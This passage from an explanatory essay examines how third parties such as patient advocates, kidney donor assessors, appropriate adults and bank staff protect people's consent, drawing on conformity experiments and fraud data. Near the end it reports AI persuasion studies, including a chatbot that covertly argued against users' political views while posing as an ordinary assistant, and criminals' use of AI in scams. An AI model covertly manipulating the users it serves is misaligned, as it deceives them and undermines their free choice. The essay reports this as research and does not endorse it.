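The hospital must tell Leila that she can have an advocate, but somebody usually has to ask for one. This works badly for a patient who is frightened, heavily medicated or convinced that everyone there is against her. Newbigging's team recommended that patients get an advocate unless they opt out.

The Mental Health Act 2025 adopts that approach. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) explains that hospitals will have to notify the advocacy service, which can then approach the patient. According to the British Institute of Human Rights' *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025*, the opt-out system covers all detained patients, while informal patients, who are in hospital without being detained, will be offered an advocate. Bevan Brittan's *Mental Health Act 2025* notes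 that this offer is new in England. Informal patients may need the help as much as Leila does, since a patient who stays only because she expects the doctors to detain her if she leaves has little choice about being there.

None of this had taken effect by July 2026. Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025* describes a phased introduction, with a new code of practice and further regulations to come. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the sections that took effect on 18 February 2026, which mostly concern prisoners and patients discharged from hospital under conditions. In July, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* still had no timetable for the remaining changes. Until ministers bring the new rules into force, it is still up to Leila to ask.

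Automatic referral will not guarantee a useful visit. Children in police custody almost always get an appropriate adult, but often many hours late. If referrals double and the number of advocates doesn't, Leila may get ten minutes with someone who has five more patients to see. If hospitals introduce automatic referral in random order, researchers could measure what advocates achieve by tracking treatment changes, appeals and discharges.

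### The 2026 judgment on care homes

A court has narrowed access to a different safeguard. Arthur recovers from his operation and moves to a care home, where the doors are locked and staff go with him whenever he leaves. He cannot understand the decision about where he lives, but he smiles and says he likes it.

In its 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, the Supreme Court held that someone in Arthur's position was deprived of his liberty if he was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, even if he seemed content. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* says that such a finding led to two independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in court. The representative is often a relative or friend. If nobody suitable is available, a paid representative or a capacity advocate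 can take the role.

Referrals for these safeguards rose about 24-fold, from 13,700 in the year before *Cheshire West* to 332,455 in 2023/24 (Souresh and Cairns, 2026, *A new era for detention in care*).

On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the 2014 decision. Courts must now weigh a person's whole situation, including how normal it is and whether he objects. A person who lacks legal capacity can still give "valid consent" to confinement if he is aware enough of his living arrangements to know and communicate whether he is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about his feelings, nobody should infer that he consents.

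The case came from Northern Ireland, but it also affects England and Wales. *The AGNI Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) points out that the Mental Capacity Acts in both jurisdictions define deprivation of liberty by reference to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The safeguards therefore shrink when a court reads Article 5 more narrowly.

Arthur may therefore lose both his representative and the capacity advocate whose only task was to support him through this process. He would still have been entitled to an advocate for the amputation and for the move, because those duties depend on his lacking capacity and having no family. The judgment also doesn't change Leila's entitlement, because it comes from her detention under the Mental Health Act.

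Oliver Lewis, the barrister for three charities that intervened in the case, told the International Bar Association that people might seem to consent because they were under pressure or afraid of their carers. Arthur knows that the person who hears his answer may be dressing him the next day. A representative from outside the home would be well placed to find out what he really thinks, but he may now get one only if somebody already doubts that he is content. The custody officer's decision about Sean creates the same difficulty.

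The old rule also had drawbacks, because it required a formal process for many people who were plainly happy where they lived and gave their views no weight in deciding whether they were confined. A short private talk between Arthur and someone from outside the home, before anyone records that he consents, would address much of Lewis's concern without restoring the whole process.

### A kidney donor in the United Kingdom

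Anna is 34 and wants to give a kidney to her brother Mark. The transplant team explains the operation and its risks, including her death, and warns her that the kidney may fail in Mark's body. She may withdraw at any time before the surgeons remove her kidney. Once the team has her consent and considers her fit to donate, her doctor refers the case to the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which regulates living donation.

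Under the Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), going ahead on Anna's consent alone would be illegal. The HTA must be satisfied that she has validly consented and that nobody has rewarded her or will reward her. It must also have a report from an independent assessor who has interviewed her and Mark separately.

The Human Tissue Authority (HTA)'s *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, updated 2024) describes how assessors interview donors and recipients. Assessors need HTA training but no medical qualification. They usually work at a hospital that performs transplants or refers patients for transplant, and the hospital may pay them for the role. They must have no connection with the donor, the recipient or the transplant team, and they should not see the donor's medical notes.

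The assessor asks Anna what the doctors said about the operation, and who said it. If Anna can't describe the risks, the assessor may prompt her but mustn't supply the answer, and has to pause the interview until a doctor has explained the risks again. The assessor also asks about pressure and payment. If Mark is taking the family on holiday after the operation, this may be a harmless treat or Anna's only reason for agreeing, so the assessor asks them both what the holiday means to them.

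To protect Anna's privacy, the guidance requires her to spend part of the interview alone with the assessor, and no relative may interpret for her. If the interview is by video, the assessor can ask her to turn the camera around the room. Mark may not be on the call, even muted and with his camera off.

The assessor then asks Mark whether he or anyone else he knows of has pressured Anna to donate. Finally, she interviews them together and watches how they behave towards each other. The law requires only the separate interviews, and the HTA added the joint one as a matter of policy.

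The assessor's report goes to the HTA and stays confidential from the transplant team. HTA staff decide on most donations between relatives, and a panel of three board members decides on some others, including donations to strangers and exchanges between two incompatible donor-recipient pairs. The HTA decides on the balance of probabilities. If Anna feels she owes it to Mark to donate, the HTA is unlikely to refuse for that reason, since many donors put pressure on themselves. But her consent would be invalid if she were donating only because somebody else was pressuring her.

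### Approvals without refusals

The Human Tissue Authority (HTA) approved 1,115 living donations in the year to March 2025. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) records 994 living donors in the same period. The difference of 121 does not show how many people changed their minds, because some operations take place in the following year, some donors or recipients fall ill, and the HTA can approve pairs in the kidney exchange scheme before they have a match. The HTA also gives a separate approval when a donor names a second person to receive the organ in case the first transplant proves impossible.

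The number of refusals would be more useful, but Porter's *Key Insights on Living Organ Donation in 2024* gives only the 1,105 approvals for that year. Even a count of refusals would miss what may be the assessors' most valuable work. If Anna tells the assessor that she does not want to donate, the assessor helps her tell the transplant team, and her doctor withdraws the referral. The interview has spared her an unwanted operation, but her case is not counted as a refusal because the HTA no longer has a decision to make.

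### An advocate inside the American hospital

The United States has required transplant centres to provide an independent living donor advocate since 2007. *The Independent Living Donor Advocate* (Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues, 2015) traces the rule partly to a liver donor's death in 2002 and the subsequent review of donor care in New York State. The advocate may be a nurse, social worker, psychologist, chaplain or doctor. The advocate cannot be someone who routinely works with transplant recipients, but can be an employee of the transplant programme, which may want to perform more transplants. The paper therefore recommends that the advocate also report to someone outside the programme.

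In the United States, Anna might meet her advocate several times. Hays and colleagues advise seeing the donor late enough to test what she has understood, but early enough to help her decide. The advocate asks Anna to explain the risks in her own words and looks for signs of pressure. The advocate shares her findings with Anna's medical team but not with Mark's. If Anna is unsure, the advocate can suggest a cooling-off period. If Anna wants to stop, the advocate helps her withdraw and work out what to tell Mark. The advocate can also help if Anna wishes to be declared "not a candidate", which may spare her from refusing her brother directly.

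It is less clear whether the advocate can stop a donation that Anna and the surgeons both want. Hays and colleagues found no federal guidance on this. They recommend a veto that the advocate could use only if the donor was unwilling, did not understand the risks or was at high risk of coercion. Opponents prefer a decision by the whole team, including the advocate, because her colleagues may know more about the donor. Both sides want an appeals process for disputes that discussion can't settle.

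Advocates' practice also varied. In a national survey by Steel and colleagues, which Hays and colleagues cite, 53% of respondents said they attended donor selection meetings, where a veto would be easiest to use. Only 18% thought an advocate had to be outside the donor team to be independent. These answers show that many advocates work closely with hospital staff, but not how many believe they may block a donation. In *Ethical Challenges in Independent Living Donor Advocacy* (2021), Vittone and Crowell surveyed advocates again about their obligations because earlier answers about ethical problems had differed so much.

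### What a private interview can bring out

Anna may tell a stranger something she can't say in front of Mark, for example that their father will never forgive her if she backs out. The assessor also sees Mark alone and can compare their accounts. If Anna says that Mark begged her for months and Mark says she volunteered at once, the assessor knows what to ask about next. In the joint interview, the assessor may notice that Anna, who talked freely alone, falls silent beside Mark.

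The HTA's guidance is public, so a determined father can rehearse answers with his daughter before the interview. Some pressure also continues afterward. The HTA has to notify both Anna and Mark of its decision, and it gives reasons when it is not satisfied. If Mark's notice includes those reasons, he could learn what she said. Withdrawing is safer for Anna because the HTA then makes no decision, but she still has to tell her family something. An American advocate's help with that conversation may matter as much to her as privacy in the interview.

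A third party's power to block a decision can also make the person making it less frank. If Anna has decided to donate despite her father's threats, she has good reason not to mention them, since the assessor's report could stop Mark from getting her kidney. Leila can tell everything to her advocate, who can neither start nor stop her treatment.

The drug court trial is only a rough guide to how well private talks work for donors, because its clients were deciding whether to join a study. Hays and colleagues still listed how advocates affect donors' regret and satisfaction among the questions for future research.

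### Blocking a willing donor

A veto may override an adult who wants to save her brother's life. Anna could reasonably accept a serious risk for Mark's sake. Hays and colleagues' narrow veto partly answers this objection, because the advocate could not stop Anna just for taking a risk the advocate would not take herself. If Anna is donating only because her father has threatened her, stopping the operation does not override a free choice.

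If coercion is rare, even a careful assessor may stop more willing donors than coerced ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 donors, 20 are acting under serious pressure. The assessors detect half of them and wrongly doubt 2% of the other 980. If they refuse everyone they doubt, they turn away about 30 people, about 20 of whom wanted to donate. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why assessors who suspect pressure should usually ask more questions before refusing a donor.

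Delay is often a better first response. *Risk Assessment and Management for Potential Living Kidney Donors* describes a "third-party" commission that can give a negative opinion and suggest further assessment or more time to decide. A few weeks might give Anna time to talk to someone outside the family, though waiting could be dangerous if Mark is very ill.

If the HTA refuses to approve a transplant in the United Kingdom, Anna can ask for a review, and the HTA must then make a fresh decision. The 2006 regulations on transplants, made under the Human Tissue Act 2004, give this right to any "specified person", which under Code F includes Mark and the referring doctor. This protects a willing donor whom the HTA has misjudged, but it also lets a recipient who has been pressuring his sister to donate ask for another decision.

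Giving Leila's advocate a veto would be harder to justify. If the HTA wrongly stops Anna's donation, Mark may suffer terribly, but Anna keeps two healthy kidneys and can try again. If an advocate wrongly stopped Leila's medication, Leila herself might stay ill and spend longer in hospital.

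## Why another person's presence changes a decision, and what observers miss

Leila's advocate cannot stop the hospital from treating her, and the volunteer who sits with Sean cannot stop his interview. A third party without that power can protect someone only by making it easier for them to refuse or by making the person asking behave better. Psychologists have tested both effects, mostly in laboratories and often with students. They have also found that people who are not under pressure tend to underestimate it, so a third party may miss the pressure they are there to notice.

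### An ally who disagrees with the group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put college students in groups of seven to nine and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People doing this alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. But all except one member of each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that the 123 real subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

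Asch then gave the subject one ally, who called out the correct line. Errors fell to a quarter of their previous rate, or about 9%. They fell to 9% even when the ally chose a line that was further off than the majority's. A dissenter whose wrong answer was closer to the truth than the majority's reduced the majority's effect by only about a third.

An ally might help by confirming what the subject sees or simply by disagreeing with the majority. In 1971 Allen and Levine tried an ally whose thick glasses and complaints about his eyesight made him an obviously unreliable judge. According to Macmillan's *Conformity*, a textbook chapter, people still conformed less when he dissented. His answers were poor evidence of the lines' length, so much of his help was probably social. Sean's mother may likewise make it easier for him to refuse even if she knows no law, though a solicitor might do it better.

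With a truthful ally for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects were completely independent. When the ally then joined the majority, the subjects gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he left for an appointment with the dean than when he joined the majority. A volunteer who questions a request and then goes along with it may therefore undo the good she did by questioning it.

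Subjects felt warmly toward the ally but denied that he was the reason they had stood firm. All those who had yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about studies that rely on interviews, because people may not notice that a third party helped them, or that they needed help.

The pressure that Asch found still exists. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, each facing five confederates, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers reduced it to 25%, and the conformity rate for political opinions was 38%. They cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Wöhner, in *The Limits of Conformity*, found almost as much conformity among 201 members of the general public, and more when the confederates were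 smartly dressed and had prestigious jobs. Neither of these newer studies tested whether an ally relieves the pressure.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that accounts of Asch's work stress conformity even though most answers given under pressure were independent. Asch's main experiment also used a group, whereas most requests for consent come from one person. A single opponent hardly affected Asch's subjects, who then made errors only 3.6% of the time. But that opponent was a fellow student with no power over them, unlike a neurologist who controls a patient's treatment.

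### Peers who refuse an authority

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 come closer to this situation, because the pressure came from somebody in charge. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many people continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and changed the set-up many times. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results, including these:

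| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, with one teacher | 25 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urged the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 |
| A fellow teacher gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| The experimenter left (two similar versions) | 24 of 80 |

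The fellow teachers were also actors. When two of them refused to go on, the share of volunteers who continued to the end fell from 63% to 10%. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that refusing peers still had one of the largest effects after allowing for other differences. But only one version had refusing peers, so this result still rests on the same 40 people. Many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and the experimenter often departed from his script.

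When Jerry Burger partly replicated Milgram's work in 2009, he had one person refuse before the volunteer took over, but about as many volunteers were willing to continue as when nobody had refused. Milgram had used two refusers, but Burger's procedure also differed in other ways, so it isn't clear whether the second refuser made the difference. This uncertainty matters because institutions usually provide only one third party.

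Milgram's volunteers were deciding whether to hurt someone else, while a person asked for consent mainly risks harm to himself. The peers who refused had also received the same orders as the volunteer. An appropriate adult can tell Sean that he may stay silent, but the detective isn't questioning her, so she can't set an example by staying silent herself and letting him see what happens.

The version with two experimenters may be a better model for a solicitor or a consent monitor. In that version, one authority contradicted the other, and few volunteers continued. Someone with nearly the same standing as the asker may be able to help without being in the same position as the person asked.

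### An asker who knows someone is watching

Medford and colleagues credited appropriate adults with making police interviews fairer, but custody officers had chosen which adult suspects got one. In 2014, Saul Kassin and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which 61 police investigators questioned people about a staged crime. A hidden camera filmed every session, but the researchers told only a random half of the officers about it. The officers who knew about the camera were less likely to play down the seriousness of the offence, a common way of coaxing a confession. The suspects, who did not know which officers had been told, felt that the informed officers were trying less hard to make them confess.

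This is good evidence that knowing about an audience can restrain the person asking, though it comes from one fairly small experiment with an invented crime. It is weaker evidence of what an appropriate adult adds to an interview that the police are already recording. A witness might do more to change a neurologist's conversation with her patient, since that usually goes unrecorded.

The effect also depends on what the watcher wants. In Milgram's experiments, far more volunteers gave the strongest shocks when the experimenter stayed in the room to watch them than when he left. A researcher whose supervisor sits in on a consent conversation may become more careful, or may push harder because the supervisor needs participants. A monitor restrains the researcher only if she believes the monitor cares how she asks and can do something about it.

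Some people don't realise that their requests put pressure on others. Vanessa Bohns and colleagues have had participants approach more than 14,000 strangers with requests such as to lend a phone or vandalise a library book. Face-to-face requests like these are harder to refuse than people expect, even when the person asking has little authority. A well-meaning neurologist may therefore think she is only making a suggestion. An observer can correct this only if they notice the pressure she has missed.

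### The unlocked phone

Observers may miss the pressure too. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) describes two experiments with American university students. In the first, an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". All but three did. Another 100 students sat in the same laboratory and only imagined the request. Of this group, 28% thought they would hand over their phone, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

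On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had faced the request rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on average, while those imagining it expected 4.1.

In the second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they could refuse without losing their place in the study or their payment. Of those who then faced the request, 83% complied, compared with 90% of those who had not been told this. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with only about 50 people in each group, the experiment cannot rule out a real drop of 15 percentage points. Being told they could refuse did not make the students feel significantly freer either.

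Of all the students who heard or read the notice, including those who only imagined the request, 81% understood that they could refuse without consequences. But refusing was still awkward, because turning down someone standing in front of you can imply that the request is improper or the asker untrustworthy. A third party who only explains that the person may refuse may therefore do little to help. In the experiment, however, the notice came from the asker. An independent person might be more convincing, particularly to suspects like the Ohio motorists in an earlier study, many of whom consented to a search because they assumed the police would search them anyway.

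A student handing a phone to another student is in a different position from a suspect facing a detective, so Sommers and Bohns also checked whether people misjudge real encounters with the police. They used records from Los Angeles, where officers asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search during six months in 2006 and all but three agreed. They then asked 99 people online to guess the percentage who agreed, offering a dollar for a nearly exact answer, and the average guess was 65%. The police figure seems almost too high, and officers may not have recorded every refusal, but the true rate would have to be far lower to match the guesses.

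Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, tested whether the same bias holds for other kinds of search and other groups of people. People who had faced a request described their response as more mindless than forecasters expected. If people often agree before thinking, a third party could help just by slowing the conversation down, for instance by asking for ten minutes alone with the person before he answers.

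### Why a pressured consent can look free

People judge how someone else feels partly by imagining themselves in the same situation. A calm monitor who isn't being asked for anything may imagine refusing easily and conclude that the patient could have refused too. In research that Sommers and Bohns describe, people who had just watched a frightening film were better at predicting their own reluctance to perform on a stage, apparently because they were already anxious. Judges seem to make the same mistake as other observers. One review of hundreds of American cases found that courts typically gave no weight to defendants' statements that they had felt they had no choice about a search.

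A monitor may see little sign of reluctance, even though they can see the patient's face and the students who misjudged the phone request had only imagined it. Experimenters noted that 56 of the 103 students in the first study handed over their phones without hesitating and 15 hesitated but said nothing. Another 28 asked a question first, often just to clarify the instructions. Only two expressed any unease or objection. A monitor with a checklist would probably have recorded nearly all of these as free decisions.

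Asking "Do you know you can say no?" would not have helped much, because most of those who knew still complied. It would be better to ask the patient in private, "How hard would it be to say no to your neurologist?" The third party could also offer to deliver the answer, so that the patient doesn't have to refuse his neurologist to her face. In one of Milgram's variations, fewer people obeyed when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. Delivering the answer for the patient spares him the awkward moment, but it doesn't remove his fear of what the neurologist might do once she knows it.

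A former patient who remembers agreeing to something she didn't want might be a better monitor than a compliance officer. Students who had just faced the phone request were much more likely than those who hadn't to think that a reasonable person would comply. That doesn't prove they would recognise pressure on someone else, and some may have been justifying what they had done, but the idea would be easy to test.

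### When the third party says nothing

Allies in the experiments disagreed aloud, but most appropriate adults say little. The ones Farrugia and Gabbert studied intervened on only about one in eight of the occasions when they should have. Asch required everyone to announce an answer, so his results don't directly show how a silent companion affects a decision.

Sean could easily take the volunteer's silence for agreement. Suppose the detective asks an unfair question and Sean glances at the volunteer, who looks down at her notes. He may conclude that the question is normal and that he has to answer it. He knows that she is there to protect him, so her silence may influence him more than a stranger's would. A patient deciding whether to sign a consent form could be influenced in a similar way if he sees the monitor pick up her pen to countersign before he has decided.

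It is uncertain how much harm this does. In Asch's experiment, adding a second opponent raised the error rate from 3.6% to 13.6%, so one more voice on the asker's side can matter. In Milgram's experiment, two peers who openly urged obedience raised the number who obeyed only from 25 people in 40 to 29, a difference that could be due to chance. Where the asker already has a lot of authority, a silent third party may do more harm by leaving the person without the ally he was supposed to have than by adding pressure.

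The phone experiment could be adapted to measure this. The experimenter could introduce a stranger as independent, who would then say nothing, tell the student that she need not agree, or refuse to hand over his own phone. Another group would have no stranger present. The researchers would need a milder request that only about half of people normally accept, because when over 90% comply, a silent stranger could hardly raise the rate.

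Third parties may expect to speak up and then find that they can't. Sommers and Bohns cite an experiment with 72 people in which half of those imagining a homophobic insult predicted that they would confront the speaker, but none of those who witnessed one did. Milgram's participants were most obedient, at 37 out of 40, when somebody else gave the shocks and they only read out questions. An appropriate adult also has a secondary part in a process that someone else runs, and may feel that it isn't her place to stop it. Volunteers probably need to practise interrupting a detective, since knowing that they're allowed to may help them no more than the notice helped the students.

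A volunteer can speak up without urging the person to refuse. If she always urged refusal, she would obstruct people who wanted to agree. Asch's subjects conformed less when an ally disagreed with the majority, even when the ally's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. This suggests that open disagreement can help without pointing to the right choice. The volunteer could tell the detective in front of Sean that she found a question confusing or wanted a break. Sean would then have seen someone disagree with the detective before deciding whether to do so himself.

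## Persuaders who adapt to the third party: fraud and AI systems

The detective has to question Sean with a volunteer sitting beside him, but a fraudster has more freedom to work around a third party. He often knows that a bank employee may ask about a payment, so he can tell his victim what to say before she reaches the counter. Bank staff have other work to do, but they act as a third party when they question a payment, and unlike an appropriate adult, they can refuse to let it go ahead.

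### Keeping other people out

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal deceives the victim into sending the money herself. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, records about 248,000 such cases in 2025, with losses of £576 million.

*The Psychology of Scams*, a study by the British consumer group Which?, draws on interviews with 20 victims in 2022. Aliyah, 19, asked her sister to leave the room after a man claiming to be from her bank told her to make sure she was alone because the matter was private. Francesca, 63, hid an online romance unprompted because she expected her son to call her desperate. She later thought that hearing him say it might have made her stop and think.

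The man who took £9,000 from Ruth, 54, described each screen of her banking app before it appeared, including the fraud warning, and told her how to get past it. He also said he had booked her an appointment at her branch for the following Monday. This comforted Ruth because she could raise any doubts there. In effect, he had offered her a third party she could consult only after she had paid, and when she arrived on Monday there was no appointment.

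Some fraudsters turn the victim against the people who might help. According to UK Finance, criminals posing as police ask victims to join an undercover investigation of their own bank branch. A victim who believes this will take a cashier's concern as a sign that the cashier is involved. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* describes how a false policeman told 85-year-old Helen that contacting her bank or talking to anyone could cause problems for his investigation. He then persuaded her to buy gold bars from a jeweller, who may well ask fewer questions than a bank.

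### Rehearsed answers

Criminals posing as the National Crime Agency persuaded a Lloyds customer, Miss P, to move £30,000. Which? reports that they coached her to tell her branch she didn't want all her savings in one place. Lloyds says its staff followed the correct procedure and found nothing to worry them, but Miss P says nobody asked her anything. When she tried to move more money the next day, staff blocked the payment and sat down with her, and the scam soon came to light. This suggests staff could overcome the coaching, although a second large payment in two days was also more suspicious than the first.

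*Would I lie to you?* (2026), from the Australian bank ANZ, warns that criminals now give customers scripts and cover stories. For example, they tell people investing in cryptocurrency to say that they did their own research and that nobody is helping them. Some customers come into branches wearing headphones, or with a phone in their pocket, and receive instructions as they speak. The fraudster may hear each question and supply the answer. ANZ doesn't say how often this happens, but the possibility matters for any safeguard that relies on a private conversation. An assessor interviewing a kidney donor by video can ask her to turn the camera around the room, but that would not reveal an earpiece.

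A cashier's question can also fail when the fraudster hasn't coached the victim. Susan, 64, lost £2,200 to someone who pretended to be her daughter by text message. She recalled the cashier asking something like "are you sure it's genuine?", and she was sure, because the fraudster had already convinced her. Asking whether she had spoken to her daughter on the old number would have tested the story itself.

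Victims may also try to bypass an employee who recognises the scam. In a telephone call published by Saga, a British company for people over 50, a Lloyds employee refused to send £10,000 to a woman she believed a romance fraudster had invented. The customer replied that he would go to a branch, show his driving licence and refuse to answer questions. The bank's power to block the payment protects him only if the branch also uses it.

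### Trained bank staff

BankSafe is an American course, created by AARP, an organisation for people over 50, that teaches bank and credit union staff to recognise when someone is exploiting an older customer. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who had taken the course with others who had not, in a pilot that AARP says involved 1,816 employees from 82 institutions. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports that over six months the trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the others. Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents.

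The twelvefold difference may depend heavily on one customer. Trained employees saved $900,915 in total and untrained employees saved $54,384, which implies about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results a customer who avoided losing $500,000. If a trained employee prevented that loss, it accounts for more than half of the trained group's total. Without it, trained employees would have saved about $385 each, which is still five or six times as much as untrained employees saved.

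Neither AARP's announcement nor Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) mentions random assignment. If the more motivated branches took the training, they might have stopped more fraud without it. Trained staff may also have recorded what they stopped more carefully. AARP's director of BankSafe was an author of the evaluation. AARP has since cited an estimate, based on this study, that the training has prevented nearly $300 million in thefts since 2019, but the estimate is no more reliable than the study's comparison. The announcements also don't count the honest payments that staff delayed, so they don't show how often trained employees obstructed customers who knew what they were doing.

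Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, did assign training at random, to 78 of 154 people preparing to work in health and social care. The training explained how experts use the details of a case to recognise financial abuse, and both groups judged cases online before and after it. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a further analysis of the trial, reports that the training improved the trainees' decisions. This is better evidence that people can learn the warning signs, but the trainees judged case descriptions and did not have to question a customer who was repeating what a fraudster had told them to say.

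### Calling the police

Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam can make an emergency call to the police. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers came to a branch because roofers who had already taken £16,000 for gutter work wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers.

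UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, an average of about £4,900 for each of 12,034 calls. The calls led to 136 arrests. A fraudster on the telephone may be in another country, so the low number of arrests doesn't mean that most calls were false alarms.

These are the industry's own figures, with no comparison group. Some customers might have changed their minds without the police, and others may have gone home and sent the money by phone. Customers lost £35.8 million in 2025 through authorised payments made in branches. If this figure and the amount stopped covered the same kinds of payment, staff would be stopping about 60% of the money at risk. The true share is probably lower, because a stopped payment is counted as a success that day, but a victim who passes the checks may not discover the fraud for years.

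Most victims never meet a bank employee. In 2020 branches handled nearly 4% of these fraudulent payments and 10% of the money. By 2025 those shares had fallen to 1% and 6%, and more than half of the money went through mobile apps. People have moved to banking apps for ordinary reasons, but the change helps fraudsters, who can coach a victim past a warning on a screen more easily than through a conversation with bank staff. Police can tell a bank in advance that a customer is vulnerable to fraud, but they sent only 741 of these notices in 2025.

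### Delaying the payment

Many scams depend on haste. Susan was caring for her dying father when the message came, and thought she had no time to look into it. Which? notes that banks' terms let them delay a payment if they reasonably suspect fraud. A two-day delay would have helped Ruth, who paid on a Saturday and discovered the fraud at her branch on the Monday.

A delay of a few days would probably be less help to the victim of a romance scam, who makes nearly ten payments on average. A scammer who has spent months winning her trust can easily explain the delay, or use it to coach her on her answers.

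The best recent British evaluation concerns repaying scam victims rather than delaying payments. Since October 2024 banks have had to repay most victims of scams that use Faster Payments, the usual system for domestic transfers. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses through that system then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the work, also reports that there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams and that the firms with the most fraud improved most. A presentation by Frontier Economics appears to exclude the legislation on delayed payments from the evaluation, so the fall is not evidence that delays work.

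It suggests that a third party may protect people better when its employer pays for its mistakes. But the same rule gives banks a reason to refuse honest payments, because a bank that wrongly blocks a customer's payment usually owes her far less than the cost of a scam.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) warns that fraudsters may also have adapted, moving some fraud beyond the reach of the rules. In UK Finance's data, losses through international payments, which the repayment rule doesn't cover, rose by 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million, but losses through Faster Payments also rose, by 20%. UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after the fraud began, so its figures and Frontier's estimate may both be right.

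### AI against expert persuaders

A human fraudster needs time to coach a victim. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in UK Finance's report that criminals already use AI to personalise and automate their attacks. Researchers have also measured how well AI systems persuade people in ordinary conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. Each participant chatted by text with a human or an AI system, and the researchers did not say which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. In the fourth, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus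 to give to Save the Children.

| Human persuaders | What the researchers measured | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 56 world championship debaters | Opinion, from 0 to 100 | 6.0 points |
| 43 debaters after coaching | Opinion, from 0 to 100 | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Opinion, from 0 to 100 | 5.9 points |
| 18 professional canvassers | Donation out of £1 | 14.7p |

The human experts could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers in the third experiment had a week to prepare and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations. The coached debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them. In the two experiments with debaters, AI still moved opinion by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did.

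In the donation experiment, the canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much, although the paper's first version gave the figure as nearly three times. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly range from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the ratio is much less certain than the fact that AI raised more.

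AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

Among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise before they vote, but less so about consent, because a kidney donor whose doubts return months later cannot take the kidney back.

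Other experiments suggest that AI is persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven AI models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Labelling a message as AI-generated may not protect people. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the labels made no difference, although most participants believed them.

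### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The effect was much weaker when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

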